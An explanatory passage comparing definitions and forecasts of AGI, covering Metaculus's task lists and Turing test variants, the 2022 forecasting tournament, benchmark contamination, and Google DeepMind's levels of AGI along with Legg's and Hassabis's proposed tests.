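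The pass mark, by contrast, is low. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five humans, that means rating it above only one of them. The AI would reach this mark if each judge named the participant most likely to be a machine, out of all six, and at least half the judges named a human.

Judges who guessed at random would pick the AI one time in six. The AI would still pass if judges identified it half the time, which is three times as often as chance. With four judges, a perfect imitator would pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner silver rules. Barnett's version is therefore less likely to fail a good system through bad luck, and its expert judges make it harder for a weak system to pass.

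It also tests less than the four-task list in some respects. Any format that allows natural language is acceptable, so images and audio are optional. An expert judge can ask about law or programming during the two hours, which partly covers what MMLU and APPS test, but a conversation can't show whether a system could build a model car.

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a pass on the new Turing test was 7 February 2029, about 14 months before the median for the four-task question. By October 2025, the Turing test median had moved to 10 May 2029 and the four-task median to October 2033. The widening gap may reflect doubts about the robotics task, though only 175 people had forecast the Turing test question, about a tenth as many as the four-task question.

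Small differences in the rules seem to matter to forecasters. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asks about a public bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass by 2029. In October 2025 the community put the chance of a pass at 85%. The median of May 2029 for Barnett's informed test implies a chance only a little above 50% by the same deadline.

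### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used most of the four-task definition in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast well and to explain their reasoning persuasively.

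The tournament's definition of "advanced AI" kept the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the knowledge test and the APPS problems. It replaced the model car with Montezuma's Revenge, the video game from the weak AGI question, and so required no robotics.

According to the institute's account, written with Rose Hadshar, the superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The 90% ranges ran from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and from 2029 to 2097 for the experts. Fewer than 60 of the 169 participants answered this question. On the day the tournament closed, 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for Barnett's question was 2040. The Metaculus crowd therefore expected AI to complete the list with the robot sooner than either tournament group expected it to complete the list without the robot.

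A follow-up survey suggests that the participants did not see these four tasks as equivalent to replacing human workers. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that caused a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, ten years after their median date for the four tasks, and experts gave it 25%. More people answered the survey than the tournament question, and they had no incentive to be accurate, but the gap between the forecasts is too large to dismiss easily.

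The tournament forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They record what careful forecasters thought before language models became widely used, and are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

### The forecast since October 2025

In October 2025, the median forecast for Barnett's question was in 2033. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records that it stayed there until at least late February 2026, then moved to September 2032 by mid-March. By 6 December 2026, it was 15 April 2030.

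| Date of copy | Median | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | about 1,800 | Barnett |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | about 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | about 1,900 | Metaculus |

The median forecast moved about three and a half years earlier in 14 months, with most of the change after mid-March. General-purpose models were learning to control robots during that time, which would have given forecasters a reason to see assembling the model car as less of an obstacle. They may also have been responding to faster AI progress in general.

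The fall looks smaller over a longer period. On 22 February 2025 the Metaculus median was 4 April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Forecasters then moved the median more than three years later before returning almost exactly to the original date. The expected wait still shortened, from just over five years in February 2025 to about three years and four months in December 2026.

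## Why a fixed list of tasks does not separate weak from strong AGI

For years, critics have argued against reading Metaculus's two lists as a low and a high mark on the same scale, with the time between them showing how long AI takes to go from barely general to fully general. The forecasts don't fit that reading well either. Choosing better tasks would help only a little, because most of the problems come from using any fixed list.

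### The last task decides the date

A system meets a list only when it can do every task on it, so the date depends on the last task it learns to do. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of being able to do each of four tasks by a given year. If the four chances are independent, the chance that it can do all of them is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that AI can do either all four or none, the chance is 80%. It could be as low as 20% if AI would fail at most one task. Forecasts for the separate tasks aren't enough to determine which of these figures is right.

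The same arithmetic makes the expected date later. With four independent tasks, the chance that all of them have been completed reaches 50% only when the chance for each one reaches about 84%.

AI abilities are correlated, because a better model tends to be better at many things. The correlation breaks down when a requirement depends little on the model's ability, such as the need for someone to stage a Loebner-style contest. That may help explain why the median forecast for Anthony's question has moved later since December 2024, when it was 11 December 2026, even though AI advanced faster than most people expected for much of that time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders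 had slightly overestimated it.

The model car is probably the last task on the strong list that AI will manage, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Forecasting AGI* suggested in February 2025. It treated the forecast as only a rough proxy for the arrival of AGI, because an AI able to do every purely intellectual task might arrive before the forecasting question resolved.

### Training for the list

A developer could also design a system specifically for the listed tasks. Three of the four weak AGI tasks (the Winograd sentences, the SAT and the video game) are narrow, and skill at them is weak evidence of skill at anything else. One critic suggested that a company might build a system to do well on these three just to get publicity for its supposed AGI.

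Defenders of the list reply that one unified system must do all the tasks, so they expect any system that qualifies to be able to do much more.

The critic replied that a neural network can be a single system without being general. Someone could fine-tune an existing language model, meaning train it further, on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would then do all three, with no separate part for the game, and could still explain its answers and describe its progress as it played. The rules don't forbid training for the listed tasks. The defender accepted this but said nobody seemed to be doing it.

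The critic is right about the wording. In practice, the Turing test is the main safeguard against a narrow system passing, because a judge can ask about anything and a developer can hardly prepare a system for that without making it fairly general. Whether the definition measures generality therefore depends mainly on one of its four tasks, and on how thoroughly the judges question the system.

There is evidence that some models' training favours known tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on familiar benchmark tasks and on modified versions of them. The models scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower, respectively, on the modified versions. Most of their skill may well be real, but some of it didn't carry over when the tasks changed.

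### Different abilities, not just higher ones

Only the strong list includes work by a robot. A system that could only do desk work might pass the strong list if developers gave it good control of a robot arm, without improving at any mental task.

The strong list omits the weak list's video game and its exam read from images, so a system could in principle qualify as strong AGI without qualifying as weak AGI. The rules for settling the questions make this more plausible, because a credible statement from the developers can settle the strong question, whereas someone has to test a system to settle the weak one.

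Critics have also complained that both lists leave out long projects and new scientific ideas. Most of the tasks are short, so a system could do all of them and still be unable to complete a project that takes several months. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting. Such results don't count towards meeting these definitions, although exploring 24 rooms of a 1980s video game is required.

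### Questions that leak into training data

SAT papers, WinoGrande, MMLU and APPS are all public, so their questions and answers can end up in the text that developers use for training. Researchers call this contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes four ways it can happen:

- the training data contains the questions and answers themselves;
- it contains the source material behind the questions;
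- it is more recent than the events the model is supposed to predict, so the model only has to remember them;
- it contains so many questions of the same pattern that the model can answer new ones without the intended reasoning.

Developers can search their data for copied wording, but this works only for the first kind, and even then it can miss rephrased questions. *Benchmark Contamination* cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model's scores to GPT-4's level.

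Even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mixed copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, into the training data of small language models. With a single copy, the error fell below the lowest level that the researchers estimated clean data could achieve with any amount of computing power. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the size of the effect may be different in leading models.

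Leaked benchmark content does reach large models, though. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that base models, which have not yet had their final rounds of training, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. In a music-harmony task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, although the instructions did not mention them.

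According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people circulate them. As a benchmark ages, most of its remaining information therefore comes from a few hard questions that have not leaked, so the overall score becomes a poorer guide to ability. This is a problem for a forecasting question that may stay open for decades. Its criterion treats a 90% score on WinoGrande in 2027 the same as one in 2020, although the earlier score was much stronger evidence of common sense.

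### Systems that no list can rank

Suppose one system passes only the first two tasks on a list of four, and another passes only the last two. The list doesn't define which has done more. Four pass-or-fail tasks allow 16 different results, which make 120 pairs. In 55 of those pairs, each system passes a task the other fails, so the list can't rank them. With ten tasks, this is true of almost nine pairs in ten. Such pairs are less common among real systems, since newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, but real systems' abilities are uneven enough that some pairs still can't be ranked.

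Adding up or averaging the results would rank every pair of systems, but requires deciding how much a law exam is worth compared with a video game. *A Definition of AGI* scored models on ten mental abilities and found that they were good at tasks that depend on knowledge but had serious weaknesses elsewhere.

*If Your AGI Definition Excludes Most Humans, It Sucks* includes a diagram in which the first system to reach human level at everything is already far above human level at most things. If AI develops this unevenly, the first system to pass a list that requires human level at every task will be one that many people would call superintelligent.

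### Superintelligence before general AI

Metaculus's forecasts imply that superintelligence will arrive before general AI, which looks impossible. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. Adding the forecast interval to the forecast date for weak AGI gives the implied date for superintelligence. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* raised the problem when the median forecast for weak AGI was still April 2026, and later forecasts show the same pattern.

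| Forecasts | Weak AGI | Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | Implied superintelligence | General AI (strong list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, undated | 14 April 2026 | 25.8 | June 2028 | 26 January 2031 |
| Anthony, late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 32.8 | July 2030 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, between mid-May and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 28.1 | January 2030 | 8 November 2030 |

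The gap between the last two columns shrank from almost three years in October 2025 to ten months in the 2026 listing. By 6 December 2026 the general AI median had moved to April 2030, still slightly later than January.

The differences between the definitions make the order harder to explain. The interval question uses Anthony's four tasks to define weak AGI. It defines superintelligence as an AI that can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Its examples include professional sport, preparing food, psychotherapy and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may design robots or other AIs to do the work, and it has up to seven days to learn or invent an ability it lacks. Such a system could certainly assemble a model Ferrari, so it should satisfy the strong AGI list within a week.

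Part of the explanation may be that different people answered the two questions. The 2026 listing had 357 forecasters on the interval question and about 1,900 on the general AI question. Some may not know about the other questions, and others may forget to update old forecasts.

The implied dates also depend on adding medians, but the sum of two medians is not always the median of the sum. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in one, two or ten years, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow one, two or ten years after that, independently of the first date. Each median is two years, so they add up to four, but the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, and their median is 11.

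The real forecasts have the same kind of long tail. In the 2026 listing, the middle half of the interval forecast runs from 8.45 to 117 months. Fitting smooth curves to the published figures and treating the two forecasts as independent gives a median date for superintelligence of roughly 2032. This is later than the date for general AI, so the forecasts no longer contradict each other. The same calculation for October 2025 gives a date around mid-2033, about the same as the date for general AI.

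Assuming independence makes it easier to reconcile the forecasts. If weak AGI comes late because AI progress is slow, superintelligence will probably take longer to follow, and the median then falls towards the simple sum. So the 2026 forecasts may well be consistent, but the October 2025 ones are harder to reconcile.

Whatever explains the order, the forecast interval between the weak and strong lists is a poor measure of growing generality. In the 2026 listing it was 38 months, ten months longer than the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence. Forecasts also depend on the kind of system. In late October 2025, forecasters expected a superintelligent "oracle" (usually an AI that only answers questions) 22.4 months after weak AGI, and a full superintelligence 32.6 months after weak AGI.

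### The case for lists

Unlike vaguer definitions, a list lets other people check the result and makes the author choose the criteria before knowing how AI will turn out. *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the following 12 months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, therefore asks how anyone will be able to grade that prediction. Benaich does grade old predictions, and when one has several parts he counts all of them, not just the easiest. Of the ten from the previous year, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

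Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a forecasting panel that defined AGI as surpassing top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050, more than two decades after the Metaculus date for weak AGI. The written definitions show that the two groups were forecasting very different things.

Without definitions, people can also disagree only about what to call AGI. *The Problem with the Current State of AGI Definitions*, a 2022 forum post, describes one person who thinks AGI arrived with DeepMind's model Gato and another who thinks no machine will ever qualify. They may expect the same things to happen over the next few years. With a list of tasks, they would at least have to say what they expect.

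A list keeps both advantages if people read it literally, as a forecast of when one system will do four particular things. The problem is the label "AGI", which encourages people to draw conclusions about everything the list leaves out.

### New tasks every year

As an alternative to a fixed list, Metaculus proposed an annual event that would test the most general AI systems available on tasks that its organisers changed each year and kept from developers beforehand. The event was meant to measure what the AI researcher François Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Metaculus wanted a numerical score that could distinguish even weakly general systems, rather than a verdict of "general" or "not general". Forecasters would also get feedback within a year instead of waiting decades.

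Fresh questions reduce contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this by hiding details that a model could not work out from the rest of the question, then asking the model to fill them in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. The researchers suspected that patterns in some of the new problems still helped the models guess. Keeping the questions secret can't prevent this fourth kind of contamination.

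Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question the testers send. One commenter on Metaculus's proposal suggested that companies could agree not to record the tests. Another pointed out that many desirable tasks, such as reacting correctly to an unfamiliar road sign while driving, are hard to turn into a benchmark. Splitting them into steps would allow partial credit but create much more work for organisers and developers.

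Changing the tasks also makes scores from different years harder to compare. If the top score rises from 60% to 70%, the systems may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. The organisers would have to run older systems on the new tasks to find out.

The main objection was about safety. A commenter feared that a well-publicised contest would push developers to chase higher scores and so make AI more capable sooner. At least three other people at or associated with the research organisation Rethink Priorities weakly agreed. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it should not go ahead with the contest before carefully considering the consequences and consulting disinterested parties. A supporter thought the contest might improve safety by showing the public that AGI was close enough to require a response. The worry about extra competition is probably weaker now, because AI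 companies already compete on so many public tests that one more would add little pressure.

### A longer list of definitions

*The Problem with the Current State of AGI Definitions* gives each standard its own name to clarify the vocabulary. The draft has 18 entries. "Nano AGI" only has to beat chance on an online multiple-choice test it has not trained on. "Truck AGI" can drive a truck across the United States, "Book AGI" can write a bestseller from a one-paragraph prompt, and "Lawyer AGI" can win a court case against a human lawyer. The entries also include both Metaculus lists, and the last, "Impossible AGI", is for people who will never accept that a machine qualifies.

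The names show which standard a speaker means, but they don't form a scale, because the draft doesn't establish whether driving a truck takes more general ability than writing a bestseller. The post also acknowledges that most people would fail nearly all of the tests. It rejects one proposal, replacing more than half of all human jobs, because no individual could do that many. A commenter disagreed, estimating that about three weeks of training would be enough for many jobs.

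Other commenters warned that new definitions usually add to the old ones instead of replacing them, and that developers would learn to game any combined measure. The most useful suggestion was to ask the same forecasters a series of questions that differ only in how they define AGI. That would remove one possible explanation for Metaculus's odd results and show how much of the difference between two forecast dates comes from the definitions.

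### Easy and hard versions of each task

Planned Obsolescence offers a more modest fix. In January 2026 its author chose five kinds of work and set two tasks in each: a low-end task that AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a high-end task with about a 20% chance. The author scored them on 13 August with considerable help from two AI models.

| Kind of work | Low-end task | Status in August 2026 | High-end task | Status in August 2026 |
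|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
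| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text game, or a visual novel, as good as admired examples | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a leading journal | Arguably met |

Pairing the tasks addresses several problems with the Metaculus lists. The two tasks in each row require similar abilities, so the second is a harder version of the first. Because each row has its own score, one awkward task can't delay the results for the others.

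The method still relies on judgement. The author concluded that the two video tasks were too close in difficulty, and that choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify had favoured AI. The mathematics result depends on what counts as writing a paper. AI had produced the proofs, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal. The two AI assistants disagreed about the birthday party, and one of them assumed that an AI had probably organised such a party somewhere without anyone reporting it.

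Uneven abilities also remain a problem. AI had arguably done the high-end task in mathematics before there was a clear case of it doing the low-end task in logistics. The pairs of tasks can show progress within each kind of work, but giving the whole system a single grade would still require someone to decide how much weight each pair gets.

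## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) defined levels of AGI without choosing the tasks to test for them. They rate an AI system by how well it performs compared with people and by whether it can do one kind of task or many. They wanted a scale like the standard levels of driving automation, which had made it easier to discuss progress and policy on self-driving cars. The group, which included Shane Legg, released a first version of the paper in 2023 and revised it in September 2025.

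### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI or similar ideas and drew six principles from them:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** What counts is what a system can do. It doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do.
2. **Generality and performance.** A model that will attempt anything but often gets it wrong does not qualify.
3. **Mental tasks, not physical ones.** Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require them. It does require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
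4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if law or safety concerns keep it out of use.
5. **Ecological validity.** The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, including for social or artistic reasons, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. **A path, not a single endpoint.** Each level should have its own tests and its own known risks.

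Because physical work is optional, a system could reach the top of this scale without being able to build Barnett's model Ferrari. The principles also count against a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked that the test used a long, complex, real-world task, but thought it was too narrow and worried about rewarding an AI only for profit.

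### The grid

The grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six levels of performance.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1, emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
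| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4, exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

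Levels 2 and above compare an AI system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues originally called level 4 "virtuoso".

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "emerging AGI" because they judged them competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only at the emerging level for most others, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. The 2025 revision kept this assessment, so its ratings of general systems, including "not yet achieved", are best read as describing the systems of 2023.

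Other definitions of AGI also fit on the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived corresponds to emerging AGI. Competent AGI best matches many older definitions, while Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's standard, which concerns replacing human labour, at exceptional AGI. Two people could therefore have disagreed in 2023 about whether AGI existed but agreed on ChatGPT's level.

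### Rating an uneven system

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on "most" tasks, so it may perform far above that level on some of them. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system is expert at 55, competent at 25 and only emerging at the remaining 20. Its level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most".

| Share required | What the system achieves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Expert on 55% | Expert AGI |
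| At least 80% | Competent or better on 80% | Competent AGI |
| At least 90% | Emerging or better on 100% | Emerging AGI |

Morris and colleagues decline to set the required share of tasks. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. By that standard, the system in the example is probably emerging AGI, even though it matches the top tenth of skilled adults on more than half the tasks.

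A system's level also depends on which tasks testers choose. If they expanded a set of 100 tasks with 20 that the system did badly, the share on which it was competent would fall from 80% to 67%. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether some abilities should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory, a system that couldn't do so would miss the level however well it did on other tasks.

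"Levels of AGI" also suggests a stricter rule, under which anyone can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. The rule allows for remaining failures that are too specialised or unusual to matter in practice, but the paper doesn't define how specialised or unusual they must be.

A single grade doesn't show how much a model's abilities vary, so *Levels of AGI* recommends that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model. The order in which a model gains abilities can also affect safety. A model that became very good at chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous even at a fairly low overall level.

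### Why autonomy has its own scale

People can choose how much to let a capable system do by itself. Morris and colleagues therefore describe autonomy on a separate scale.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1, tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
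| 2, consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3, collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4, expert | AI leads, with human guidance or help | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5, agent | AI works fully autonomously | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

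Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people don't have to grant it. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, learners will need cars they can drive themselves, and some people will want to drive for pleasure. OpenAI's five stages, by contrast, treat working as an agent as a higher stage in itself.

Separate scales for ability and autonomy also make risks easier to assess. Users may trust an AI consultant's answers too much. With a fully autonomous agent, Morris and colleagues worry more about misaligned goals and the concentration of power. Ability brings its own risks, and they expect expert AGI to displace many workers but make fewer plain mistakes than weaker systems.

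Morris and colleagues pair full autonomy with exceptional AGI, which now looks doubtful. Developers already let models work alone for many hours, as in Claude Opus 4.7's 14-hour software project, though no one has shown that these models are exceptional AGI. Such examples don't quite refute the pairing, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous (level 5) agent acts as people intend without continuous supervision and consults them when it should.

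### A living benchmark

Morris and colleagues said a test for AGI should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, creativity and learning new skills. They also wanted some tasks to be open-ended or interactive, even if people then had to judge the results. They did not write the test themselves because they thought the job was too complex for one group and should involve other organisations and disciplines.

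Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so "Levels of AGI" proposed a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for creating and accepting new tasks. To earn a level, a system would have to pass most of the benchmark, including tasks the testers had added.

The benefits and drawbacks are much the same as for the annual contest that Metaculus proposed, except that someone would also have to find out how well skilled adults do each new task.

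Morris and colleagues also leave open whether those adults may use tools, including AI, and think the answer may depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, it makes sense to compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids. The same reasoning is awkward for office work, because if skilled workers normally use AI, the human baseline rises whenever AI improves, and a system might never get far ahead of people who use it.

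"Levels of AGI" leans towards testing dangerous abilities as well, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, because most of these also have good uses. The tests could run in isolation from the outside world, but a public benchmark might still help malicious people train AI systems for those abilities.

DeepMind returned to the problem of measurement in 2026 with a framework of mental abilities, which the next section describes.

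### Problems with percentiles

Comparing AI only with skilled adults makes a level much harder to reach when the skill is rare. If one adult in ten has a skill, and all of them are better at it than everyone else, the median skilled adult is at the 95th percentile of all adults. If only one adult in a hundred has the skill, the median skilled adult is at the 99.5th percentile. "Competent" is therefore a fairly modest standard for everyday writing but a very high one for research mathematics, and it also depends on who counts as skilled.

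Morris and colleagues don't always compare systems with people skilled at the task, as their own levels require. They rate DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people are not skilled illustrators. They also put Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, a level below Stockfish. They do call the placements approximate.

Showing that a system reaches a high percentile takes many human participants. To show with 95% confidence that a system is at or above the 99th percentile, testers would need it to beat about 300 randomly chosen skilled adults without a loss. They would have to repeat this for most of the tasks on the benchmark. Competent AGI is much easier to test, because a few dozen people are often enough to tell whether a system is well above the median. At level 5, no sample can show that a system outperforms everyone, so testers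 would have to settle for showing that it beats the best people they could find.

Percentiles also don't account for cost. A system could match the top tenth of lawyers and still be useless to a law firm if it cost 50 times as much. The LEAP panel's definition, which Lee cites, caps the cost and requires the system to handle 90% of tasks, a share that Morris and colleagues left open. On the grid, that is roughly expert AGI with a price limit. Morris and colleagues could reply that price is a matter of deployment, which they deliberately exclude.

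Todd's point that employers hire specialists supports the comparison with skilled adults. But each person is skilled at only a few things, so no one would reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most mental tasks, and no one would count as competent AGI. That standard is reasonable for judging when AI could replace skilled workers in general, but less reasonable for judging when a machine has the kind of general intelligence an ordinary person has.

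### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Legg uses a simpler scale that starts with ordinary people. He explains it in a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025):

- **Minimal AGI** can do at least the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do.
- **Full AGI** covers everything human minds can achieve, including exceptional feats such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony.
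- **Superintelligence** goes far beyond human ability. Legg has tried several times to define it precisely and found serious problems with every attempt.

He chose the bar for minimal AGI because a system below it would fail at things we expect almost anyone to be able to do, while a much higher bar would exclude many people. He doesn't think minimal AGI would necessarily transform the world, since a typical person is unlikely to invent the successor to quantum theory.

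Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. In the first, the system attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which testers know how well people typically do. If it fails any, it is not minimal AGI. If it passes, a team spends a month or more looking for a mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may use any method, including examining the system's internal workings. If they can't find one after a few months, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived for most practical purposes. He had outlined the same combination of a broad test and a search for gaps in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

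Legg requires success at every task, so he does not have to define "most". But people would also fail this rule if it were taken literally. Someone with a 99% chance of completing each of 1,000 independent tasks would have about one chance in 23,000 of completing them all. Testers would have to separate occasional slips from real inability. Legg hints at a way to do this when he says that minimal AGI should no longer fail in ways that would surprise us in a person.

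The second stage is hard to train for because the developer doesn't know what the team will try. Its result depends on the team's ability and persistence, and someone would still have to settle arguments about what people can "typically" do.

### Legg's forecasts and the models of 2026

In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast he first published on his blog in 2009. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He thought models were still poor at learning over long periods, as a person does in a new job, and at reasoning about pictures. For example, a model might recognise two cars but not realise that the one that looked smaller was larger and further away.

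In September 2026, Legg still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). On 25 November he raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. If "by 2028" included 2028 itself, the new deadline is a year earlier, and his view has changed by more than the difference in percentages.

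Nobody appears to have published a full rating of a 2026 model on the levels grid. The AGI Society lists the framework among the proposals relevant to GPT-6 Astra, but notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Of the grid's creators, Legg came closest to giving a verdict on Astra with his September remark, but he did not assign it a level.

A new rating would certainly differ from the 2023 one, because mathematics has gone from one of language models' main weaknesses to one of their greatest strengths. But a model could be exceptional at mathematics and still not be competent AGI, depending on what share of tasks it must perform well and whether it must be able to learn new skills.

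In September, the DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps to lead, acknowledged that AI still failed at some basic tasks but said it expected those gaps to close soon (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, so even within Google DeepMind, a date for "AGI" can refer to quite different systems.

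### The top of the scale

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every human at a wide range of tasks, possibly including things people can't do at all, such as communicating with animals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as greater intelligence and ability than a large organisation of humans. Legg worked on both papers. The newer standard is higher, since an AI could be better than any individual at every task and still achieve less than a company with 10,000 employees. Genewein and colleagues place "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal, at the far end of the continuum.

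Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, thinks AGI should have the full range of human mental abilities, and he proposes an "Einstein test" for original thought. As Kanchwala describes it in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

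The system could build on special relativity and on Einstein's argument, made by 1911, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. It would still have to work out that matter and energy curve space and time, and find the equations that describe how.

QbitAI's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) describes a different version and dates it to February 2026. The system would know only the science of 1901 and have to produce Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity and the explanations of the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. This version requires several breakthroughs instead of one, and special relativity becomes part of the answer.

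Either version is appealing because the system could not have memorised the result. Ensuring this would take care, since a later edition or a wrongly dated document could reveal the answer. The researchers, who would know the answer, might also steer the system towards it with their questions. A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the system might fail because it had learned too little, not because it lacked originality.

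The test is too hard to serve as a lower bar for AGI, because almost every physicist would fail it. A system that passed could still be unable to do some everyday mental tasks, so Hassabis's requirement for the full range of abilities would need to be tested separately.

In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala, although other outlets gave different figures. Legg's December 2025 forecasts put full AGI in the early 2030s if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, so Hassabis seems to expect a similarly capable system somewhat sooner.

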